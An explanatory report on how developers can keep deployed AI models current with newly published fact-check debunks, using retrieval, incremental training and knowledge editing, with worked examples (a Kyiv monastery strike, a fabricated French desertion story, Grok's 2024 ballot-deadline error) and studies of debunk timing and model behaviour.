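# Keeping deployed AI models current on newly debunked claims without retraining

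## What does it mean for a deployed model to treat a claim as false?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word well. More training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, which the developer then deploys as a chatbot or as a component of other companies' products. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. But new false claims keep appearing, fastest during wars, epidemics and elections, and fact-checkers keep publishing debunks, which are findings, backed by evidence, that a specific claim is false. A deployed model will therefore get questions about claims that were invented and debunked after its training ended. Developers and users have several ways to bring its answers into line with those debunks without retraining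 it from scratch.

### Weights, context and the knowledge cutoff

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, with no documents supplied. Training stores this knowledge as tendencies to continue a text one way rather than another, not as sentences that someone could look up. Many passages on a subject contribute to each tendency, so a single fact is hard to locate and change. The model can also draw on its context, the text it receives along with the question: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The model processes the context afresh for each answer without changing its weights, so an article that a user pastes into one conversation affects only the answers in that conversation.

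Parametric knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. Published cutoffs don't always match that definition. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one of the leading models of autumn 2026, gives 30 April 2026, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web crawling up to about May and some data from as late as August. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, although its training data runs to July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about events for years, so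 a crawl soon after an event captures only the earliest pages. For a false claim, those pages may well contain the claim but not yet the debunk.

Training a new model moves the cutoff forward, but slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra from scratch on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and put it on the EU market on 3 September 2026, four months after its stated cutoff. Models also stay in use long after their cutoffs. Anthropic still offered Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, a year and a half past its reliable cutoff, and will not retire Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is June 2026, before September 2027. A new release doesn't always have newer knowledge, either. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for the later Fable 5.2. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of retraining a frontier model from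 scratch as prohibitive. Developers occasionally pay it to get a more capable model, but not to add a single debunking, such as a Kharkiv newsroom's refutation of a Telegram post.

### Repeating, hedging and rejecting

A model asked about a false claim can repeat it, hedge, or reject it. The model repeats the claim if it asserts the claim or bases an answer on it, and rejects the claim if it clearly says the claim is untrue. Answers in between are hedges, including those that relay the claim and then express doubt about it.

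The US broadcaster NPR used much the same distinction to score chatbot answers in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in 2026. Its reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, to question six chatbots about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They checked whether each answer opened with an accurate yes or no or a direct challenge to a misleading question, whether the body accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether the answer reached the correct conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, and one that met none counted as a complete fail. NPR labelled the rest "muddled" and counted them as failures too.

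That last decision is open to dispute. One of the narratives claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who went to France for medical treatment in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it, and described what the magazine had supposedly reported. It cautioned only in the sixth paragraph that no French or Ukrainian government source seemed to confirm the number. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it excuses everything before it. A Google spokesperson objected that NPR's method was too strict, arguing that many "failed" responses gave readers useful context and links. NPR's strict standard seems better for updating a model, because once a good debunk exists, a reader who stops after the first paragraph should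 not come away believing the false claim.

Until a claim has been debunked, a hedged answer can be the most accurate one available. On the morning after a night-time strike, when two governments blame each other and no wreckage has been shown, rejecting either government's account outright would be a guess. A model should therefore be expected to treat a claim as false only once someone has published evidence against it.

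A model can appear to reject a claim when it only lacks information about the event. Suppose Russia carries out an attack after a model's training data ends. If a user asks whether Ukraine did it, the model may answer that it has no record of such an attack, but it would probably give the same answer if the user asked about Russia. A model treats a claim as false in a useful sense only if it rejects the claim and still accepts related true statements. It should also be able to describe the claim, because a user may want to know who spread it and why.

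Someone who already believes a false claim may ask a question that contains it as a false premise, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" An answer that lists motives would confirm the claim without stating it. Most "why" questions have true premises, so supplying reasons is usually right, and a model can easily answer "no" to "Did this happen?" and then explain why it happened. A correction that works only on neutral questions would miss people who already believe the claim, who need it most. NPR and NewsGuard therefore wrote one neutral and one leading question for each of their 15 narratives. Every chatbot they tested challenged the premise about the monastery.

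### Debunks with a replacement and debunks without one

Most research on updating models concerns ordinary new facts. When a country elects a new president, a new answer replaces one that was true until recently, and thousands of pages state the new answer plainly. A debunk is harder to add. The claim was never true, and if it is recent, the model's weights may hold no answer about it. The debunk has to restate the claim in order to deny it, and training a model on such denials can leave it asserting the claim. Meanwhile, other sites keep publishing the claim as fact.

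Some debunks supply a true answer to replace the false one. In the early hours of 15 June 2026, during a Russian air attack on Kyiv, a fire broke out at the Dormition Cathedral of the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery and UNESCO World Heritage site. According to Papachristou's (2026) Reuters dispatch, *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery*, Russia's Defence Ministry denied responsibility and blamed a US-made Patriot air defence missile, possibly an expired one. Ukraine's investigators instead blamed a Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed attack drone. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shows wreckage of ‘Geran’ drone used by russia*, its officers found fragments of the drone's fuselage and engine and put the impact at 01:50. The fact-checking site StopFake based its debunk on that finding and also cited a journalist who said he had seen direct hits and heard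 no air defence nearby.

The identification of the weapon comes from one party to the war, but the broader attribution to Russia has outside support. ICOMOS, the international council for monuments and sites, condemned that night's drone and missile attacks as Russia's and singled out the damage to the cathedral.

A replacement can also rebut claims other than the one it was written for. StopFake lists several contradictory Russian versions of the story, including that Ukrainian air defence hit the monastery by accident and that President Zelensky had it destroyed "on British instructions". A model that can state that a Russian drone struck the cathedral has grounds to reject both without a separate debunk for either. The replacement alone is not enough to reject another version, that someone planted the drone fragments on the roof beforehand, because that version casts doubt on the evidence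 for the replacement itself.

The claim about soldiers in France has no such counterpart. On 10 April 2026, pro-Russian Telegram channels with a combined audience of over 550,000 claimed that more than 20,000 Ukrainian troops had left French hospitals and were living in the country illegally. They cited an investigation by *Le Point*, and some posts carried a video with its logo. On 24 April, the Kharkiv newsroom Gwara Media published a refutation, *No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn’t desert after being sent to France* (2026), which reports that the magazine had published neither the investigation nor the video. A clip of a French politician supposedly commenting on the soldiers came from a recording in which she criticised Donald Trump, and a hospital shown in a picture was in Latvia.

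Ukraine's health ministry also told Gwara Media that France had treated 239 Ukrainian patients in four years, including both soldiers and civilians. The fake video had claimed that every third serviceman sent to France in 2025 stayed, which with 20,000 deserters would imply some 60,000 patients in a single year. The claim is therefore impossible on the ministry's figures. However, the figure of 239 does not show how many soldiers stayed illegally, and nobody has published a true number for that. A model can correctly say only that the story is a fabrication and that no evidence supports it. This is a denial-only debunk, which suits some updating methods badly because there is no new answer to install.

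The two claims also fall on different sides of GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of 30 April. Gwara Media published its debunk of the French claim six days before the cutoff, so the model's training data could contain that claim, with or without the refutation. The monastery burned six weeks after the cutoff.

### Three routes, and who can take them

Retrieval doesn't change the weights. When a question comes in, a search system looks for relevant documents, such as StopFake's article, and adds them to the context before the model answers. The update is a document that the search can find. If the software runs no search, or the search misses the article, the model relies on its parametric knowledge. Anyone can use this method, including a user who pastes a fact-check into the chat. OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports.

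Incremental training means training the existing model further on new material. In continued pretraining, the developer uses large amounts of ordinary recent text and keeps the original objective of predicting the next word. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of documents or example answers, such as a month's fact-checks or a few hundred questions with the right replies. A cheaper variant, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction that the software adds to them. All of these methods require control of the weights or a provider that will run the training for a customer. The second option is becoming less available. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning, and OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning. According to the company's *Deprecations*, the service closed to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January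 2027.

Knowledge editing targets one fact at a time. The editor specifies a prompt and its new answer, and an algorithm computes a change to the weights that produces that answer while affecting as little else as possible. This is easy to specify for the monastery claim, where the prompt could be "What struck the cathedral?" and the new answer "a Russian drone." For the French claim, the editor would first have to decide what the new answer should be. Only someone with the weights can make these edits, which means the developer or, if the developer releases the weights, anyone who has downloaded them.

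*Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of all three approaches, marks retrieval as the only one that works on a model with closed weights. A fact-checking organisation that wants a leading commercial chatbot to stop repeating a claim therefore cannot make the correction itself, but it can publish a page that search tools will find or ask the company for help.

### The tests an update must pass

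Any of these routes can produce one right answer to one question, so a stricter test is needed. Wang and colleagues use four measures from earlier work on editing. Reliability means that the model gives the intended answer to the intended question. Generalization extends this to rephrasings, and portability extends it to reasoning chains and related facts. Locality means that answers outside the scope of the update stay the same. These measures leave out two requirements for news. Updates must be fast, because a claim does much of its harm early, and reversible, because fact-checkers sometimes get things wrong and investigators revise their findings.

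| The update must… | Monastery | Soldiers in France |
|---|---|---|
| take effect quickly | "Did a Patriot missile hit the Lavra?" gets a "no" soon after the debunk appears | "Did thousands of soldiers stay illegally?" gets a "no" soon after the debunk appears |
| survive rewording | "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" | "What is France doing about the 20,000 deserters?" |
| reach related answers | "Whose weapon damaged a World Heritage site in Kyiv in June 2026?" | "Did *Le Point* uncover a draft-evasion scheme in French hospitals?" |
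| leave unrelated answers alone | "Does Ukraine use Patriot missiles?" is still "yes" | "Has France treated wounded Ukrainians?" is still "yes" |
| permit withdrawal | if investigators identify a different weapon, the answer can change | if real cases of desertion come to light, the denial can be narrowed |

The questions that check whether other answers have changed should include topics closely related to the debunked claim. A model that has applied the French debunk too broadly would make errors on those topics, such as denying that France treats Ukrainian soldiers at all or refusing to credit anything *Le Point* reports about the war. It would probably still name the capital of Peru correctly, so a test built on distant trivia would miss these errors.

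## How soon after a false claim spreads is there a reliable debunk?

No method can update a model with a debunk that nobody has published yet. The story about Ukrainian soldiers in French hospitals, for example, circulated for fourteen days before Gwara Media refuted it. Before a chatbot can correct a claim, someone has to notice the claim (detection) and gather evidence against it, for example by phoning a ministry or tracing a video to its original (verification). A newsroom or platform then has to release the result (publication), and a search engine has to add the page to its index (indexing). Only then can the model's answers change (the update). That last step takes almost no time if the model searches the web for each answer, but it may take weeks if the developer has to train the model on the new material.

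### How much exposure comes before each stage

The harm from a delay depends on how long people keep seeing the claim, and single posts fade quickly. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Most of those tweets were obscure, and a widely shared falsehood probably lasts longer. Such a falsehood also returns in new posts. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported narratives about the 2022 US midterm elections. The median first fact-check came out four days after a narrative appeared, and by then 79% of the posts about it were online.

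This rough example uses both findings and assumes that the rate at which a claim gains views halves every *h* hours. The share of its total views that falls in the first *t* hours is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). For a single post, *h* is about 1.33. For a narrative, the 79% figure implies an *h* of about 43 if views are proportional to the number of posts. The times in the second column are assumptions about a quick newsroom, not measurements.

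| Stage | Assumed time after first appearance | Views already past: single post | Views already past: narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 65% | 3% |
| End of verification | 20 hours | over 99% | 28% |
| Publication | 24 hours | over 99% | 32% |
| Indexing | 30 hours | over 99% | 38% |
| Update by a monthly training run | 30 days | over 99% | over 99% |

The single post has stopped spreading before anyone finishes checking it. The narrative gets 62% of its views after hour 30, so a model that can find the debunk by then is correct while those views occur. A model updated only in the monthly training run is corrected too late for almost all of them. If the fact-checkers take four days instead of one, 79% of the views have already occurred when they publish, and another six hours of indexing adds only two percentage points. Fast updating therefore helps most when the fact-check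 is also published quickly.

The steady fading is also an assumption. Real narratives climb to a peak first, so the table probably overstates exposure in the early hours. Correcting a chatbot doesn't stop anyone from seeing the claim on social media, so the percentages matter for a model only if people tend to ask about a claim around the time they see it.

### Measured delays

Much of the public timing data comes from Community Notes, through which X users write short corrections to other people's posts. X displays a note only after enough raters with differing political outlooks have judged it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30,791 notes on 25,484 health posts. The first note appeared a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict on a note, either "helpful" or "not helpful", took another 7.2 hours. The paper gives the total as a median of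 17.6 hours, although adding two medians only approximates the median of the whole wait. In the slowest tenth of cases, the first note took more than 49 hours and the verdict more than 76 hours after that. The verdict times also leave out the 87.9% of notes that never collected enough ratings for a verdict, so they make the system look faster than it is.

Notes on other topics take about as long. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes come very late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours until X displays a note, and a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. By the formula above, 87% of reposts happen within those 18.1 hours. That is close to the roughly 80% of engagement that *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte,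 2026) takes from earlier studies.

AI has sped up the writing of notes but not the rating. Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that draft notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Laprevotte tested a different rule for choosing which notes to publish by replaying 857,256 notes from late 2025 and 2026. The rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, but notes that both rules published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

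Professional fact-checkers are slower still, at least in the midterm data. They never checked 53% of the narratives, and for 32% of those they did check, the first fact-check took more than a week. They were not much more likely to check a narrative that spread fast. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, says that verification gets harder during elections and crises, when small delays also do more damage.

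Wack and colleagues searched Google for each narrative with the words "fact check" added and accepted only pages in the first ten results that credible outlets had labeled as fact-checks. A chatbot's search tool would do something similar, so the four-day figure is a fair guide to when it could find a formal debunk. But the method leaves out ordinary news reports and official statements, which may refute a claim days earlier.

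Other data are less bleak. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) reports that claims checked in 2020 had received on average 35% of their online attention when the first fact-check appeared. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 79% figure, which is based on post counts rather than attention. The share was lower for claims that attracted more attention in total, partly because later attention automatically reduces the share that came before the check. Still, a debunk of a very large claim can appear before the claim gets most of its attention.

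Earlier detection would help only a little unless verification also became faster. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared tweets from random users with tweets from the accounts those users retweet, which tend to be better connected. Links to news sites reached the retweeted accounts a median of 70 minutes earlier. The lead was the same for reliable and unreliable sites, so it can help identify stories that are about to spread, but not which of them are false. Fact-checkers may also gain less than 70 minutes, because the lead is measured against random users and they may already be watching prominent accounts.

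In the example above, starting 70 minutes sooner would reduce the share of the narrative's views that come before publication from 32% to 31%. The gain is large only if the response is nearly immediate. Angermaier and colleagues cite a simulation, based on tweets about the 2020 US election, in which removing a false claim within 30 minutes cut its spread by about 94%, while removing it after four hours cut it by 56%. Platforms can delete a post within half an hour, but newsrooms can rarely establish that a claim is false in that time.

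A late debunk is still useful because false claims come back. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 posts, and 47.8% of those posts went up after a helpful note existed. For the other posts, a note became available a median of about half a day later. The sample covers one week and two platforms, so the percentages won't hold everywhere, but the results suggest that a model with access to existing debunks could answer correctly about many newly posted claims on the day they appear.

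### Ten days of wrong ballot deadlines

In the summer of 2024, a false claim about ballot deadlines was debunked quickly, but the chatbot that produced it was slow to change. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential election on 21 July, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot built into X, which stated that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. That would have prevented the Democrats from putting a new candidate on those ballots, but the claim was false for all nine states.

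Fact-checkers had already refuted earlier versions of the claim. On 8 July, posts on X said that Wisconsin's deadline had passed, and *Deadline has not passed in Wisconsin to replace Biden on the ballot* (Karnopp, 2024) refuted them three days later. On 15 July, *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (Check Your Fact, 2024) rejected a version that added Georgia and Nevada. None of those three states was on Grok's list, so a stored verdict about Wisconsin would not have settled the question for Michigan. Karnopp's explanation would have been more useful because it gives a reason to doubt the same claim about any other state. Candidates get onto Wisconsin's ballot only when the parties certify their names, and the deadline for that fell after the Democratic convention.

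Checking Grok's list took about a day, because the people who knew the answer were eager to give it. David Becker, who runs a nonprofit that works with election officials, called the claim "100% false" on X on 21 July. *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (Payne, 2024) collected replies dated 22 July from all nine states. On 23 July, the fact-checking site PolitiFact published its verdict. *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed* (Jindal and Sherman, 2024) gave the deadline for each state.

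Grok kept giving the wrong answer until 31 July, ten days after the answer first appeared and eight days after PolitiFact's article. The date comes from a letter that the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) sent to Elon Musk, X's owner, on behalf of the chief election officials of five states. They signed it on 5 August, so it cannot have prompted the correction, and it gives no other cause. X did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*). The officials later accused X of delaying even after it knew the information was false.

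The letter did lead to a broader change. It had asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024) reports that X told the office on 21 August that it would direct them to the federal site Vote.gov instead. Grok then began its answers to election questions with a notice pointing to that site. Such a notice works for false claims that nobody has checked yet, because it sends the reader to a current source regardless of what the chatbot says next. It could not correct the screenshots of the original answer, which the officials said had reached millions of people.

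### Verdicts that change

The claim "The ballot deadline has passed" was false in July 2024 but later became true. According to the dates Jindal and Sherman collected, the deadline passed in Washington on 20 August, in Alabama on 23 August and in Indiana, the last of the nine states, on 10 September. A model updated in July to reject the claim without a date attached would have been wrong about all nine states by mid-September. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives a similar example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong today and correct next week.

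In other cases, experts change their minds even though the facts stay the same. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks and said they did not protect ordinary people from COVID-19. On 3 April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings in public. On 5 June, the World Health Organization advised governments to encourage masks where people could not keep their distance. A fact-check from March that relied on official advice to reject "everyone should wear a mask" would have been out of date within five weeks.

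The claim that the virus was man-made took longer to lose its "false" label. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would remove posts making the claim, although *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) dates the removals to April 2020. The paper dates the reversal to 27 May 2021, when Facebook allowed the posts again because the idea that the virus had escaped from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. The reversal didn't show that the claim was true. A virus can escape from a laboratory without having been manufactured, and investigators had settled neither question. A model's verdict should therefore have changed from "false" to "unsettled", not to "true".

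Anyone who updates a model should therefore store each verdict with its date, source and evidence. For Grok's list, the entry might read: "False as of 23 July 2024, according to PolitiFact, on deadlines supplied by the states; check again after 20 August." With the dates, the model can say when the verdict applied, and the maintainer knows when to review it. If an agency or newsroom changes its position, the maintainer can use the recorded source to find every entry that depends on it. Users can also see from the source that a verdict on a night-time strike comes from one of the two armies involved.

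Professional fact-checks usually supply these details, but Community Notes often don't. Arora and colleagues point out that a note may describe the situation on the day of the post without indicating when the description stops being true, and that some notes cite no outside source. The update method matters too, because retrieval, incremental training and knowledge editing differ in how easily they let someone withdraw a verdict.

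### What evidence exists when the claim appears

Researchers usually test fact-checking programs on old claims using evidence collected later, which can make a program look better than it would have been on the day of the claim. Lu and Setiawan measured the difference on AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++, two sets of real claims with known verdicts. They worked out when each piece of evidence was published and gave an open-weight language model, Qwen3-14B, up to five pieces per claim. In one condition, all the evidence dated from the day of the claim or earlier, while in the other it could also include later evidence.

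On 2,513 claims from AVeriTeC, the later evidence raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. On QuanTemp++, the gain was 0.05 points. The QuanTemp++ result is weak support for the view that later evidence makes no difference, because only about 4% of that dataset's evidence postdates the claim, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence in both conditions.

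Most of the gain on AVeriTeC came from having some evidence instead of none. Later evidence added 9.0 points for the 1,361 claims with no evidence that could be dated to before the claim, and 3.1 points for the other 1,152. The first group is probably too large, since about 60% of the evidence had no trustworthy publication date and most of that was excluded from the early condition. But the pattern fits the measured delays. The evidence needed to settle many claims appears only after they have started to spread.

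According to the paper, if this is the usual order of events, any system limited to the evidence available at the time has a "built-in ceiling". The midterm data suggest how low that ceiling can be. Fact-checkers eventually covered 63 of the 135 narratives, half of those within four days and 68% within a week. A chatbot that found every fact-check instantly and never misread one could therefore have used a published check to reject about 23% of the narratives by day four, 32% after a week and 47% in the end. Official statements and news reports would raise these figures, as they would have for the ballot deadlines. Retrieval, incremental training and knowledge editing all face the same limit, and they also make errors on claims that someone has already debunked.

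A model can still guess without evidence. Qwen3-14B judged 75.3% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly this way, but a program that rejected every claim would have done nearly as well, since about 68% of them were false. The model was probably also drawing on training data about how some of the stories turned out, since most of the claims predate the end of that data. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in the claims with placeholders, the share of true claims that Qwen3-14B recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all of the claims, showed no such fall.

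A model's training can't include the outcome of a claim made this morning. If the model defaults to "false" in such cases, it will reject real news as well as fabrications. One true claim in the test was that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine. Qwen3-14B accepted it with full confidence when given the names and rejected it with equal confidence without them.

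## How can a debunk be supplied to the model when it answers?

A model that retrieves documents when it answers can use a new debunk on the next question, and deleting the document withdraws the debunk just as quickly. The document can come from a live web search, which may also return pages that repeat the false claim, or from a curated store of fact-checks that a maintainer has selected. Retrieval is most likely to work with a curated store because every document in it is a correction.

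### From a fact-check to an answer

The maintainer first condenses each fact-check into a short record. For the claim that a Patriot missile hit the Kyiv monastery, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A US-made Patriot missile damaged the Dormition Cathedral in Kyiv on 15 June 2026 |
| Claimed by | Russia's Defence Ministry |
| Verdict | False, with the date of the last check |
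| What happened | A Russian Geran-2 drone struck the cathedral's St Stephen's Chapel |
| Evidence | Fragments of the drone's fuselage and engine; eyewitness accounts of a direct hit |
| Source | StopFake, relying on the Security Service of Ukraine |
| Check again if | investigators identify a different weapon |

The record has to make sense on its own, because the model will probably receive it without the rest of the article. If the record contained only the word "false", the model could not explain what did happen.

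Next, a small neural network called an embedding model converts the record into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vector, and when a user asks a question, it converts the question in the same way and compares the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (|*q*| |*r*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *r* is the record's. The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

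Suppose a user asks, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" The question shares almost no words with the record, so an exact-word search could easily miss it. With invented vectors of only three numbers, the question might be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and the record (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), which gives a similarity of 0.97. A record about the Ukrainian soldiers in France, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), would score 0.28.

Cosine similarity mostly reflects what a text is about, and much less whether it asserts or denies something. This helps in a curated store, where a question based on a false claim must match the text that refutes it. On the open web, a search by similarity also returns pages that spread the claim.

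The software then ranks the records by similarity and keeps the best few. Several records may concern the same night. For example, Euronews' *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* (2026) rejects posts claiming that photographers had been waiting on rooftops for the strike. A record of that debunk, at (0.7, 0.1, 0.7), would score 0.75 and come second. It would do no harm there, but a user who asked about the photographers before 3 July, when Euronews published its article, would have got only the Patriot record, which identifies the weapon but does not answer the question about the photographers. Some systems therefore add a second model that reads the question and each candidate together, which takes longer but distinguishes similar records better.

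The software places the chosen records in the context, between the developer's instructions and the question. The developer might instruct the model to rely on the records where they are relevant and to state when they are not. The model then generates its answer from all of this text. It can name the Geran-2 even if its training ended before the strike, because the name is in the context. A good answer would first reject the question's premise, then attribute the finding about the drone to Ukraine's Security Service and mention that Russia blames a Patriot. But the procedure doesn't force the model to use the record, and the model can still list Ukraine's supposed motives.

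### What curated fact-checks added in a large test

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this design on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). They asked each model to predict the ratings that the US site PolitiFact gave to claims it checked between 2007 and October 2024. The six ratings range from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which PolitiFact gives to false claims that are also ridiculous. The models could also answer "Not enough information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

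GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles for the store, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. Two people compared 100 summaries with the originals. One judged all of them faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. For each claim, the software retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt.

The study's main score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines precision, which is how often the model was right when it used that rating, and recall, which is the share of claims with that rating that the model labelled correctly. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is high only if both are high. A program that labelled every claim "False" would be right about 31% of the time on these claims, but its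 macro F1 would be only 0.08 because it would score zero on the other five ratings.

| Model | No added evidence | Web search | Six summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

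Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helped little. Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did slightly worse. Web search greatly improved the results of OpenAI's two models but did not improve those of Google's, which almost never cited a page. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that settled the claim. The summaries helped every model, raising macro F1 by 233% on average, partly because the starting scores were so low.

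Adding web search to the summaries raised GPT-4o's score slightly but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.89 to 0.81. The web pages may have distracted the smaller model from the summaries, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, reached only 0.38 even though its prompt almost always contained the answer.

These scores measure how well models use an existing fact-check, not how well they judge new claims. The store held PolitiFact's verdict on every claim in the test, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying its last few words. The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because the software used PolitiFact's own wording of the claim and the name of the person who made it. A user who asks why Ukraine bombed "the monastery" gives neither the wording nor the name. With both, the right summary was among the top six results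 98% of the time.

The models did about equally well on claims from different years, but nearly all of those years came before the models' training ended. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on material from before 2024 to 48.74% on material from after the start of 2025. A curated store could close that gap only after it has a record of the new claim.

When the search in this test didn't retrieve the right summary, the models should have answered "Not enough information", but they often chose a rating anyway. They also sometimes answered "Not enough information" when the right summary was there. The search failed for only about 3% of claims in the test, but failures would be common during a breaking story. In a war, for example, the store might have records of last month's claims but none of this morning's.

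*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's summary of the study, notes that a working store would need continuous updating and a way to handle conflicting evidence. All 15 models in the study are now out of date, and current ones may search the web much better. Models were already good at copying a verdict from a summary in 2025.

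### When the record contradicts the weights

A model trained before June 2026 learned nothing about the strike, so the monastery record contradicts little in its training. If a claim spread before the model's training cutoff, as the one about Ukrainian soldiers in France did for GPT-6 Astra, the model may have to use the record in place of what it learned.

Researchers usually study conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training by using false documents, because they can first check what the model answers without one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions on subjects such as who directed a film, and gave them a sentence with a wrong answer to each. A model that followed the document usually made an error, whereas a maintainer who supplies a debunk wants the model to follow it.

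When a sentence contradicting the model's learned answer preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model first answered from its weights and the user then presented the sentence as a new source. The models followed it least often on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 did so for 94.6% of obscure subjects but only 71.0% of popular ones, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Telling GPT-5.5 that it had answered earlier had almost no effect; the earlier answer had to appear in the conversation as the model's own.

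A system should therefore retrieve the record before the model gives its first answer. If the model has already listed Ukraine's motives for bombing the monastery, it is harder to correct with a record that arrives with the next question. Still, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user tells them to look at the evidence and sources a second time.

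Debunks of recent claims should meet little resistance, since few training documents mention those claims. Models also seem to give up wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document it was given for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that models get a question right when the fact is well represented in their training data. An old falsehood repeated on thousands of pages may be just as well represented, so it could be as hard to override as a famous fact.

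The results may also be too favourable for news, because most of the questions concerned facts that never change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents persuaded models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than popularity did. Claims about a war are closer to the disputed facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but edits to a film's entry rarely mean that its director has changed.

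Instructions had the biggest effect on whether models followed the supplied document. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed it every time. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Telling a model to rely on the documents makes sense for a curated store but would be dangerous on the open web, where the document may be the original propaganda.

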